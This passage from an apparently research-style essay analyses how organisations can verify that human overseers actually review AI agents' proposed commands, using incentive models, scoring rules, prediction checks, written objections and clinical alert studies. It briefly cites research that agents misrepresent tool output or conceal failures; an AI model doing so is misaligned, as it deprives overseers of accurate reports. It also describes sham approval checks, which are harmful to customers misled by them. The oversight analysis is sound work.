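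An organisation can compensate for a poor check by raising the stakes, but this also increases the losses of careful reviewers, who sometimes fail the check too. If the attestation costs the same with and without review, then at the smallest V that makes review worthwhile, a reviewer expects to lose k(1 − s)/(s − π) per approval from failing checks despite having done the review. This loss is $1.43 in the third row of the table. If ratifiers could pass 90% of the time instead of 60%, it would be $10, as much as the review itself costs, and reviewers would have good reason to refuse the job or demand more pay. Making the check harder to pass without review is therefore usually better than raising the penalty.

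Passing a check doesn't prove that the overseer could have found a fault in the action, because s measures only success at the check. A developer may correctly state which column a command removes without realising that the monthly invoices depend on it. Another may know the system well enough to answer without opening the request. Their π is then high, which gives them less reason to look, and passing shows that they are competent but not that they reviewed the request.

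Higher stakes also do little when an overseer cannot judge the action however hard they try, as with the developer who was new to Go. For that person, s is close to π on questions that require judging the code, so a larger reward would not make review worthwhile.

### A menu for careful and careless overseers

An organisation may also want to know which overseers are careful, so that it can send them the riskiest requests. It can't observe carefulness directly, but a menu of contracts like the one Rothschild and Stiglitz describe can reveal it. Suppose overseers can keep their ordinary terms or choose a contract that pays an extra $10 for each approval. Under that contract, the organisation checks every approval and charges the overseer $50 for each one that fails.

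An overseer who reviews and fails 5% of checks expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7.50 per approval and accepts the contract, while one who fails 40% expects 10 − 0.40 × 50 = −$10 and declines. The contract attracts anyone with a failure rate below 20%, so the organisation can infer something about an overseer's failure rate from their choice without watching them work.

These sums leave out the cost of reviewing, so they apply to people who would review under either contract. Someone who normally ratifies, and for whom a review costs $12, would decline even if they could pass 95% of checks, because $7.50 would not cover the effort. The contract also gives those who accept it a reason to keep reviewing. If they stopped and their failure rate rose from 5% to 40%, they would lose another $17.50 per approval, so they are better off reviewing unless a review costs more than that.

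The menu works only if checks are frequent or penalties are large. If the organisation checked one approval in ten and left the penalty at $50, the careless overseer would expect to earn 10 − 0.1 × 0.40 × 50 = $8 per approval. Both kinds of overseer would then accept (pooling), and the organisation would pay everyone a premium without learning who was careless. A $500 penalty would restore the original expected payoffs, but few employees would agree to risk $500 on one approval.

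Rothschild and Stiglitz make what they call the "bald assumption" that customers know their own accident probabilities. Overseers may not know their own failure rates, as the programmers' misplaced confidence in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests. An overseer who expects to fail 5% of checks but actually fails 40% will accept the contract and lose money until they learn their real failure rate from the results.

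The menu also sorts people by how often they pass checks, which depends only partly on diligence. A conscientious beginner who fails 25% of checks would lose an average of $2.50 per approval and should decline, so a manager would be wrong to take the refusal as a sign of laziness.

As in insurance, the burden of sorting falls on the low-risk people. Careful overseers risk penalties that exist only because some of their colleagues are careless. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that if few customers are accident-prone, a competitive insurance market may have no stable set of policies, because a rival insurer can profit by offering one policy that both groups prefer. An employer that sets its own terms does not face that problem, but if nearly all its overseers are careful, it may do better to trust them all than to sort them.

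### Where the assumptions fail

The review condition assumes that overseers weigh the pros and cons of reviewing. Stephenson makes a similar assumption about officials. He argues that people need not calculate consciously as long as they behave as if they did, though he accepts that experiments sometimes find they don't behave that way. Someone who clicks by reflex is not weighing anything. The condition could account for fatigue by letting k rise during the day, as concentration becomes harder. An incentive large enough in the morning may then be too small by late afternoon, which would fit the drop in vigilance that Anthropic saw over its testers' sessions.

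*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, by contrast, reports laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's model in which senders' messages were consistently more informative than the theory predicts. Some overseers will likewise tell the truth about whether they reviewed an action, even if there is no penalty for lying, so a bare statement is probably slightly better evidence of review than the model implies.

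Many overseers also have their own reasons to review. If a developer would suffer from a damaged database, reviewing is worth some amount b to them even if no one checks, and the condition becomes f(s − π)V + b ≥ k + a_R − a_N. If b is large enough, the developer will review without any added incentive, although the manager still cannot see the review.

Oversight can reduce b, the gain from doing research before a decision. Stephenson gives the example of an agency that sets a regulation. If the agency has full discretion, research raises its payoff from 75 to 100, a gain of 25. If a legislature that wants a slightly weaker rule can see all the agency's evidence and use it to set the rule it prefers, research raises the agency's payoff only from 74 to 90, a gain of 16. A manager who remakes every decision may weaken a developer's motive to study the action in the same way.

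Overseers act on the probabilities they believe. Someone who has never been checked may treat f as zero, whatever the company's policy says. The relying party can also be wrong, and for longer. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive each person is after hiring them, so they eventually see evidence against any mistaken beliefs about education. A manager seldom finds out whether an overseer really reviewed an action, so a company can keep trusting a useless form for years.

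The company also has to keep checking once overseers are reviewing, even though nearly all of them then pass and the checks start to look like a waste of money. If it stops, f falls to zero and overseers lose the incentive to review. Stephenson notes that someone overseeing officials after the fact often cannot credibly threaten to punish them for doing too little research. A company can make its threat more believable by fixing the rate of checks in advance and choosing at random which approvals to examine.

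### When the organisation prefers ratification

All of this assumes that the organisation wants to know the truth. One that answers to customers or a regulator may prefer the attestation without the review.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, a fault does $2,000 of damage, and a review costs $10 and catches 60% of faults. Each review then prevents 0.01 × 0.60 × 2,000 = $12 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But if customers bear three-quarters of the damage, the company saves only $3 by spending $10, so it would rather have its overseers ratify actions without reviewing them. It may still want to advertise that a person approves every action, since customers value that and a regulator may require it.

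Such a company can design a check that looks demanding but changes nothing. It can ask questions that anyone could answer from the title of the request, announce the checks in advance, or attach almost no penalty to failure. Each choice reduces f(s − π)V. It can also reward overseers for speed, so that they lose more by taking the time to review. The company can then truthfully report that its overseers pass 99% of checks, even though they would pass just as many without reading the requests.

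The company can also make review pointless by overruling the people who object. Stephenson observes that an official has no reason to do research if the principal will always ignore the report. If managers routinely push through actions that overseers reject, the effort a developer puts into finding a fault changes nothing.

Some weak checks result from carelessness, but people sometimes sensibly prefer to ratify an action without reviewing it. Reviewing an action that could do only a few cents of damage wastes time. The honest course is then to stop asking for approval, so that customers do not mistake the clicks for review. Makers of coding agents have begun to do this for routine commands.

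Giving the company more control over its overseers would not solve the problem. Stephenson cautions that if the principal's preferences are wrong from society's point of view, making the agent more responsive to the principal may be undesirable. Customers may be better off if someone outside the company designs the checks, or if overseers can reject an action without risking their bonuses.

Outsiders can also ask the company for an estimate of π, which it can get by having people complete the attestation without seeing the action and measuring what share pass. This test is easy to run, and a company that wanted real review would need the result itself. If the company has never run it, its customers have some reason to doubt that the attestation was meant to catch people who approve actions without reviewing them.

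## Predictions recorded before the answer is shown

A prediction made before an action runs is promising evidence that the overseer examined the action, because the result will show whether the prediction was right and an overseer who hasn't examined the action has to guess. This works only if the overseer commits to the prediction before seeing anything they could copy.

An organisation can ask the overseer to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, to forecast the action's immediate effects (such as how many rows it will delete), or to estimate the probability that the action will do harm. Most of the experiments are on deciding first, and most of the mathematics is on probability estimates. Forecasts of immediate effects have been studied less, but they suit AI agents' actions best.

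### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In this design, the overseer studies the case without seeing the AI's answer and enters a decision. The system locks that decision, shows the AI's answer, and lets the overseer keep the decision or enter a new one. The record then holds the overseer's initial and final decisions and the AI's answer.

Recording a prediction first is easy when a doctor and an AI system judge the same scan. It is harder with an agent, because the overseer has to see the agent's proposal to judge it. A company could hide the proposal and ask a developer how they would repair a billing page, but the developer would then be doing much of the agent's work, and a sound proposal might still differ from theirs. The method fits better when a second AI model also checks each command, because the developer can read the command and record a decision before seeing that model's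 verdict.

A ratifier can enter "approve" as their prediction without reading, then adopt whatever the AI recommends. If most actions are sound, that prediction will usually look right. Some people also skip the prediction if they can. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, one group had to answer each case before consulting an AI system. Six participants, all in that group, departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer.

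Early evidence that deciding first improves judgement comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI system suggested and explained replacements, but missed the main source of carbohydrates a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting an answer: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

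When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient in 8% of answers if the suggestion appeared at once, compared with 27% under the forcing designs. People working without any AI managed 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%). The three interruptions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

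When the AI was wrong, participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, they rated the forcing designs as more complex but not significantly less appealing. Dislike of these designs was clearest among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from them. A company that introduces such a design may therefore hear complaints from the overseers who benefit most.

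A medical trial published in November 2026 found no benefit from having participants answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with two graphs of the sound. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

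Both groups became less accurate as the AI did, falling from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the graphs in that block, as an extra sign that something was wrong, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the trial gives no evidence that deciding first helped.

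The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, while their final answers became less accurate. They had listened and formed a reasonable opinion, then gave it up when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the system, and only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the system's decline without prompting.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, people with bad advice did worse than people with none, even if they had to stop and think. The results may differ because the meal task made it easier for people to see why they disagreed with the AI. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already spotted the main source of carbohydrates could see that it was missing from the list. In the heart-sound trial, the physicians had the graphs as well as the sound, but the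 AI's recommendation was only "normal" or "abnormal". When they disagreed with it, they had to choose between their own reading of the recording and a system they had been told was 96% accurate.

Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI's. If the advertised figure were true, then whenever the two disagreed the physician would be right with probability

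0.80 × 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14

Switching to the AI's answer would then be sensible, and the false accuracy figure would explain the result. This account is untested, but an experiment could vary the advertised accuracy and the quality of the explanation separately while keeping the task the same. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a similar failure on a different task. In a study of 373 people, three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

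Deciding first can show that an overseer engaged with a case even if it does not improve their judgement. In the heart-sound trial, it did not improve the final answers, but the first answers were good evidence that the physicians had listened, since half of the recordings were abnormal and random clicking would have been right only half the time. A 30-second wait, by contrast, may improve judgement but leaves nothing in the record for a relying party to examine. An organisation that wants evidence of review should therefore keep the first answers and score them whenever it later learns the correct answer. If it also wants to catch errors, it could send disagreements between the overseer and the AI to a second person, so that the overseer cannot settle them by accepting the AI's answer.

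### Paying for an honest probability of harm

An overseer who decides before seeing the answer gives only a yes or a no. An organisation can learn more by asking for a probability. The overseer reads the proposed command and enters, say, a 3% chance that it will do harm. The organisation waits for an agreed period, records whether harm occurred, and pays or charges the overseer by a formula fixed in advance. But an overseer who simply ratifies the AI's proposals can enter the usual rate of harm every time.

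The formula is called a scoring rule, and it is proper if honesty maximises expected pay. The best-known example is the Brier score, which charges a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

If an overseer believes an outcome has probability p and reports r, the expected squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when r equals p, so overseers minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. This is also true of a ratifier, whose honest belief is just the usual rate.

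In an invented case, 2% of an agent's actions are harmful. A ratifier who always answers 2% has an average penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A reviewer who spots 80% of the harmful actions and raises no false alarms reports 100% for those and about 0.4% for the rest, for an average penalty of about 0.0040. Reviewing lowers the penalty by only 0.0156 per action, because harm is so rare that a thoughtless forecast is nearly always close to the truth. If a review takes $6 of effort, the company must charge about $384 for each full point of penalty to make the work worthwhile.

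It also takes a long time to tell the two people apart by their scores. There is a 36% chance that none of 50 consecutive actions is harmful, in which case a ratifier who always answers 0% gets a perfect score.

Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that a proper rule can fail to motivate any research, and economists have looked for proper rules that reward research better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with a forecaster who can pay to flip a coin of unknown bias before predicting how it will land. Under every proper rule, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting the resulting belief, but the number of flips they buy depends on the rule. In 1989 the economist Kent Osband studied a forecaster who could buy extra precision at a constant price, and found that a quadratic rule like the Brier score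 was best, given some added restrictions on the rule.

Li, Hartline and colleagues dropped those restrictions in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020). In their model, a forecaster either does the work or does not, and all payments must lie within a fixed range. The rule that rewards the work most depends only on whether the report is above or below the usual rate. They call it V-shaped because the graph of the forecaster's expected pay is lowest at the usual rate and rises in a straight line on each side.

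For the 2% example, one such rule pays $375 for a forecast above 2% if harm occurs, and $7.65 for a forecast below 2% if no harm occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing. A ratifier who always chooses the same side averages $7.50, whichever side it is. The reviewer averages $13.50, so the difference just covers the $6 of effort. But the largest payment, $375, is only slightly less than the $384 under the Brier score. No proper rule with a narrower range of payments would work, so a better formula cannot remove the problem of rare harm.

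The formula matters more when reviewers are unsure. Suppose reviewers still flag 80% of the harmful actions but raise nine false alarms for each harmful action they catch, so that a flagged action has a 10% chance of being harmful. The Brier score then needs a scale of about $4,900, while the V-shaped rule needs about $460. To use the V-shaped rule, a company has to know the usual rate of harm but not how much a review reveals. A company that doesn't know the usual rate may do better with a standard rule, since Li and colleagues found that no rule that ignores this rate could beat the quadratic rule by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

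A quadratic rule may not elicit honest predictions from people who dislike risk. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success can earn up to $100 under such a rule. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25, while a report of 50% pays $75 either way. A cautious analyst may prefer the certain $75. An overseer with the same temperament would overstate small risks. Liu and Saona derive rules that correct for this, but assume the employer knows how strongly the person dislikes risk.

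A developer may also want the action to go ahead. Suppose the company blocks any action with a forecast of 5% or more and manages to score every forecast at the $384 scale. A developer who believes the risk is 30% can report just under 5%, which raises their expected penalty by 384 × 0.25² = $24. If finishing the task today is worth more than that to them, they gain by understating the risk. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision. For example, the company could pay the developer for the inconvenience whenever it blocks an action, if it knows how much to pay.

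Scoring every forecast is difficult because nobody sees what a rejected action would have done. If the company scores only the actions that run, overseers can avoid all penalties by rejecting anything doubtful. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard solution, which is to give every option some chance of going ahead, even those with bad forecasts. Small chances make the forecasters' rewards highly variable. If the company ran one rejected action in 100 and multiplied its score by 100 to compensate, the $384 would become $38,400. The company would also be running commands that its own staff had called dangerous. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists alternatives, including scoring the forecast on something the company can observe before it decides.

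### Predicting what the action will do

A trial run can check an overseer's predictions. Suppose an agent proposes a database migration. The overseer sees the command and the code it would run, but not the agent's summary, and answers a few questions, such as which tables the command will change and how many rows it will delete. The system then runs the command on a copy of the database, compares the results with the answers and shows the overseer any mismatch. The overseer decides whether the command may run on the real database only after this comparison.

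The company gets a result within minutes for every action, including those the overseer later rejects. It can also ask about effects much more common than harm, for which giving the same answer every time scores badly. The table uses the Brier score throughout and again assumes that a review takes $6 of effort.

| What the overseer predicts | Average penalty without review | Average penalty after review | Scale that repays the effort |
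|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, in 2% of actions (80% found, no false alarms) | 0.0196 | 0.0040 | $384 |
| Harm, in 2% of actions (80% found, nine false alarms for each) | 0.0196 | 0.0184 | about $4,900 |
| An effect that 10% of actions have, which a review settles | 0.09 | 0 | $67 |
| An effect that half of actions have, which a review settles | 0.25 | 0 | $24 |

If the company scored only one action in ten, it would have to multiply the scale in each row by ten. It could still afford that for common effects, but a single forecast of harm would put thousands of dollars at stake.

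A ratifier who answers "no rows deleted" every time will usually be right if the agent seldom deletes anything. The questions therefore need answers that vary from one action to the next. They also need to be limited to effects that matter to the decision, because a list covering every possible effect would be too long to answer. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) examines how finely to divide the possible outcomes of a decision. Merging "meets target" with "exceeds target" may lose nothing, because the decision would be the same, but merging a minor failure with a major one could change it. In a migration, it matters whether the command deletes any customer accounts, while the difference between 40 and 50 deleted temporary records may not.

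Li and colleagues show that when a forecaster answers several questions, letting them choose which one counts is often much better than averaging the scores, which can be a very weak incentive. A forecaster who has done the work chooses the question where they have found something unusual. An overseer could likewise nominate the effect that would most surprise a colleague, but a ratifier would have nothing in particular to nominate.

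Predicting an action's effects can also help an overseer who is paying attention but mistaken. Before Grigorev let his agent run Terraform's destroy command, a system could have asked him what the command would delete. He would presumably have named the duplicate resources, and Terraform's own list would have shown him the mistake while he could still stop the command. Someone who has thought about a proposal can still predict its effects wrongly, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence that they weren't trying.

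An experiment on AI-written plans suggests that comparing predictions with a real result is essential. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and draft, and put an error in three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, others had to identify an assumption behind a step, and others had to do both. None of their answers counted as right or wrong. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

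The people who answered the what-if question accepted faulty work most often, significantly more than those who looked for assumptions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In the paper's adjusted analysis of accuracy, however, the assumptions group did worse than the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish which question is better. It gives a company little reason to expect much from asking people to imagine consequences when nobody checks their answers. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so their opinion is a poor guide to whether such a question works.

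A trial migration may succeed only because the copied database lacks an unusual record that makes the real migration fail. A company can rehearse an email or a payment only up to the moment of sending it. An overseer may also predict every effect correctly without realising that one of them is harmful.

### Copied predictions and predictions from another AI

The agent has usually described what it is about to do, so the easiest way for a ratifier to make a prediction is to copy that description. Suppose the description is right 95% of the time and a careful reviewer would be right 99% of the time. If the company checks every prediction, the review condition requires a stake of $150 per prediction to justify $6 of effort. If ratifiers could only guess, and were right 10% of the time, a stake of about $7 would be enough.

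Hiding the agent's summary until the overseer has answered helps a little, but a developer who has worked with the agent all afternoon has already seen its plan. The company can ask about details that the plan leaves out, and it can look at cases where the agent's description and the trial run disagree. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents sometimes misrepresent the output of their tools or conceal failures. In such cases, a developer who reads the code should sometimes predict the result correctly, while one who copies the agent's description will repeat its mistake each time. If the description is wrong 5% of the time, though, 100 predictions would yield only about five such cases.

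A developer can also paste the command into another AI model and submit its prediction, which may well be more accurate than the developer's own. Locking the answer before the trial run doesn't prevent this. The company then has evidence that a model examined the command, which it could have obtained more easily by running the model itself, but no evidence about whether the developer looked. If the developer and a popular model made identical mistakes over many predictions, that would be suspicious, but the same confusing piece of code can also mislead both people and models.

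A developer can use a second model and still review the action, for example by asking it for a prediction, noticing that the prediction contradicts the agent's description, and investigating the difference. However, the submitted number would look the same if the developer had pasted it in without reading it.

The company could run the model first, show its forecast to everyone and pay overseers only for improving on it. Copying the forecast would then earn nothing, but overseers would find it hard to make an honest improvement. Suppose an automated check raises no false alarms and finds 89% of the harmful actions in the 2% example, which is the share that Anthropic's check blocked in its tester study. An overseer who found 80% of the remaining harms would improve the average Brier score by only about 0.0018, so the company would need a scale of about $3,400 to repay $6 of effort. Anthropic's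 testers caught about 5% of the commands that its check had missed, and at that rate the company would need a scale of over $50,000.

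## Written objections and reasons

A forecast is easy to copy partly because it is only a number and doesn't show how anyone reached it. An organisation can instead ask the overseer to explain in writing why they think a command is safe or what they think is wrong with it. Courts have relied on written reasons for decades, often on subjects that the judges barely understand. A theory of why this can work for judges also helps explain when it will fail for approvals.

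### Explanations that the reader cannot assess

When a US agency issues a regulation, the businesses it affects often sue. A judge with no training in toxicology or economics then has to decide whether the regulation is reasonable. Judges usually look at how well the agency explained its decision, which lawyers call "hard look" review. One court struck down exposure limits for 428 workplace air contaminants because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not explained each limit well enough. Critics argue that a judge who cannot assess a regulation cannot assess the explanation either, and that agency lawyers can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision.

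In *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, Stephenson (2006) accepts both criticisms for the sake of argument and shows that an agency's explanation can still inform the judge. The theory assumes that regulations worth more to the agency are, on average, worth more to the court too, even if the court sets a higher standard. It also assumes that a judge can roughly tell how much effort went into an explanation from its length, detail and polish.

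Suppose a regulation will save between 0 and 20 lives, with every number equally likely. The agency knows the number, but the judge does not. The agency thinks the regulation is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, while the judge will uphold it only if the expected number is at least 18. If the agency regulates, the judge can infer that the number is between 12 and 20. The average is then 16, which is too low. But if the agency also writes an explanation that takes as much effort as the agency would spend to save four lives, the judge can infer that the regulation saves at least 16. The average is then 18, so the judge upholds the regulation without understanding any of the explanation.

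Here the judge learns how much the agency wants the regulation. A manager who drew the same inference about a developer would learn little about whether the developer had read a migration, because a developer with a deadline may badly want it to run and defend it at length without reading it.

Stephenson also considers agencies that may not have done their research. Suppose a regulation is expected to save 10 lives, and the agency thinks saving 8 would justify it. An agency that has learned nothing still expects a net gain of 2 lives from regulating, so it will spend resources worth up to 2 lives on an explanation. An agency that spends more must have learned that the regulation is likely to save more than 10. The resources spent on an explanation can therefore show that the agency is informed, even if an uninformed agency could produce the same explanation just as easily.

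With approvals, this effect is weak because faults are rare. In an invented example, running a command is worth $30 to a developer, 1% of commands are faulty, and a faulty one costs the developer $500. A command they have not reviewed is worth $30 − 0.01 × $500 = $25 to them, so they will put up to $25 of effort into justifying it. A developer who knows the command is sound will put in up to $30. Requiring a justification that takes between $25 and $30 of effort would therefore stop developers who had not reviewed the command, but not those who had found it sound. But a review saves the developer at most about $5 on average, so if it takes $6 of effort, they are better off not reviewing. They will approve the command without reviewing it if the justification takes less than $25 of effort, and drop it if the justification takes more.

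Stephenson's "ignorance tax" is more useful for approvals. This is the extra cost to an uninformed agency of producing an explanation as impressive as an informed agency's. In the review condition, it corresponds to a_N − a_R, the cost of the attestation without a review minus its cost after one. An organisation should therefore ask for text that is quick to write after a review and slow to invent without one.

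### What makes an objection useful

A useful objection is specific to the proposed action, someone else can check it, and it would change the decision if it were true.

Suppose the agent repairing the billing page proposes to delete a column called "legacy_discount" from the table of customer accounts, because the new page no longer uses it. Before the developer can approve this, the system asks for the strongest objection to it. One possible answer is:

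> Changes to the database can cause data loss or downtime. We have a backup and the tests pass, so the risk is acceptable.

Another is:

> The monthly invoice job still reads legacy_discount. It runs on the 1st and would charge those customers full price. Change that job first.

The first answer would suit almost any migration, so its writer could have given it without opening this one. A manager who checked it would probably find that it was all true. The second answer names a program that depends on the column. A colleague can confirm this in a couple of minutes by searching the code, and if it is right, the command has to wait.

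A manager can test whether an answer is specific by attaching it to a different request and seeing whether anyone notices. But a ratifier can pass that test by copying the column's name from the prompt, so the best evidence is a relevant fact, such as the invoice job, that appears in neither the request nor the agent's summary.

Most actions are sound, so a careful overseer will often have to report an objection they have already answered. For example, "The invoice job used this column until Tuesday's change, and I found nothing else that reads it" is about as informative as an unanswered objection, and just as easy to check. But an overseer has little to say about a command that lists the files in a folder, and if the system requires an objection anyway, even careful overseers will write boilerplate.

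An organisation could instead ask for reasons only when someone rejects an action. People approve the great majority of prompts, so they would write only a few notes for every hundred, and those notes are likely to be informative because the writer has to name a problem. However, the organisation would learn nothing about the approvals. The rule would also make extra work for someone who finds a fault but not for someone who clicks through every prompt.

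Asking for reasons to approve removes that imbalance, but reviewers then have to write far more notes, and they can copy a reason from the agent's own summary. Asking for the strongest objection makes copying a little harder, because an agent seldom argues against its own proposal. It should also make people look for faults, but the evidence for that is discouraging. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' experiment with AI-written plans, people who had to identify an assumption behind the plan did no better than people who just clicked "Proceed", though nobody checked what they wrote.

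*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who are appointed to argue against a group's preferred view. Sincere dissenters prompted others to produce more and better solutions, perhaps because people feel less need to answer an objection if they know its author does not believe it. The experiment studied discussion between people and did not measure how many errors they caught, so it is only loosely relevant to a developer writing alone. Still, it suggests that an organisation may gain more by making it easy for people with real doubts to object than by demanding an objection from everyone.

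### What people write when software demands a reason

Much of the evidence on requiring people to give reasons comes from hospitals and clinics. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as harmful drug interactions, and a doctor who overrides a warning often has to choose a reason from a list or type one. This resembles asking an approver for the strongest objection, except that the software supplies the objection and the doctor answers it.

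Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied overrides in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers about 7,000 alerts at another hospital. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors could close the alert only by accepting it, deferring it or giving a reason.

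| Study | Alerts overridden | Most common reason, as a share of overrides | Overrides with a typed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 60% | "Will monitor as recommended" (44%) | 3.6% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 95% | "Physician approved override" (43%) | 0.3% |
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | 92% | Will monitor as recommended (33%) | 0.6% |
| Samal and colleagues | 60% | "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (38%) | about 13% |

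The reasons in the first row come from 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so they may not be typical. But *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also lists "will monitor as recommended" among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts.

In Riyadh, the reason doctors chose most often for overriding an alert was "physician approved override", which only repeats what the click already showed. In another 38% of cases, they chose the option saying they had selected no reason. They typed a reason 13,461 times, and 9,158 of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Yet two pharmacists examined a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. Many of the alerts were apparently not worth answering, and a meaningless reason was poor evidence that the doctor had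 made a bad decision.

Slight and colleagues checked whether the stated reasons were true. In 121 cases where the override was clinically reasonable and the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, the records showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (36%). The reason "patient has already tolerated combination" was true much more often, in 63 of 78 cases (81%). A promise takes no work at the time, and a busy doctor may sincerely make it and then forget. An approval form should therefore ask what the overseer has already checked rather than what they will monitor later.

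A blank answer can also mislead. In 80 cases, doctors chose "other" and left the explanation empty, but in 70 of those the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes. A manager who treated every empty box as proof of ratification would accuse many people who had good reasons for their decision.

The comments that Samal and colleagues collected show how much the quality of answers can vary within one system. A comment of just "x" was enough to close the alert, as was "Angioedema to ACE!", which means that the patient had once had a dangerous swelling after taking the type of drug that the alert recommended.

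Doctors could also defer the alert until the next visit without giving a reason. They did this 15% of the time, and some may have done it to avoid the question. In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered the recommended drug by mistake. The researchers connect these cases to earlier findings about alerts that block people's work. If overseers have to write a paragraph to reject an agent's command but only click to approve it, some will presumably approve commands they would otherwise have stopped.

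People may take more care over reasons that their colleagues will read. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) note in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often cannot see why a doctor overrode an alert. An experiment in the United States, described in the review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, made doctors' reasons visible to other clinicians. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that did not call for them had to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record showed "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

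A pilot trial found no significant effect. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a larger trial with the same methods cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 points. This is the best evidence that requiring people to give reasons can change their decisions, though it doesn't show that the reasons were informative. Some doctors may have avoided prescribing so they wouldn't have to explain themselves in public. A company could copy the design by sending developers' reasons to whoever maintains the database and clearly showing when a developer gave none.

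Typed reasons can also expose faults in the system that asks for them. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron and Wright found that doctors' comments were a rich source of information about broken alerts, and that searching for irritable words might be a practical way to find them. A developer who writes "this prompt doesn't show which database" has identified a fault the company can fix. But the company won't learn about it unless someone reads the comments.

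### When a language model writes the text

An overseer can now have a language model write a specific, fluent justification in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures what happened to a similar kind of writing on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. The study covers about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

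To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model score a large share of them on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description, and these counted double. The other four covered general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal almost identical to one the same worker had sent elsewhere got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort by the time between opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

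In that earlier period, the signal worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on their proposals scored higher, and the same pattern held across each worker's own applications. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers responded to the tailoring, while the general qualities made no significant difference. Hired workers with higher-scoring proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

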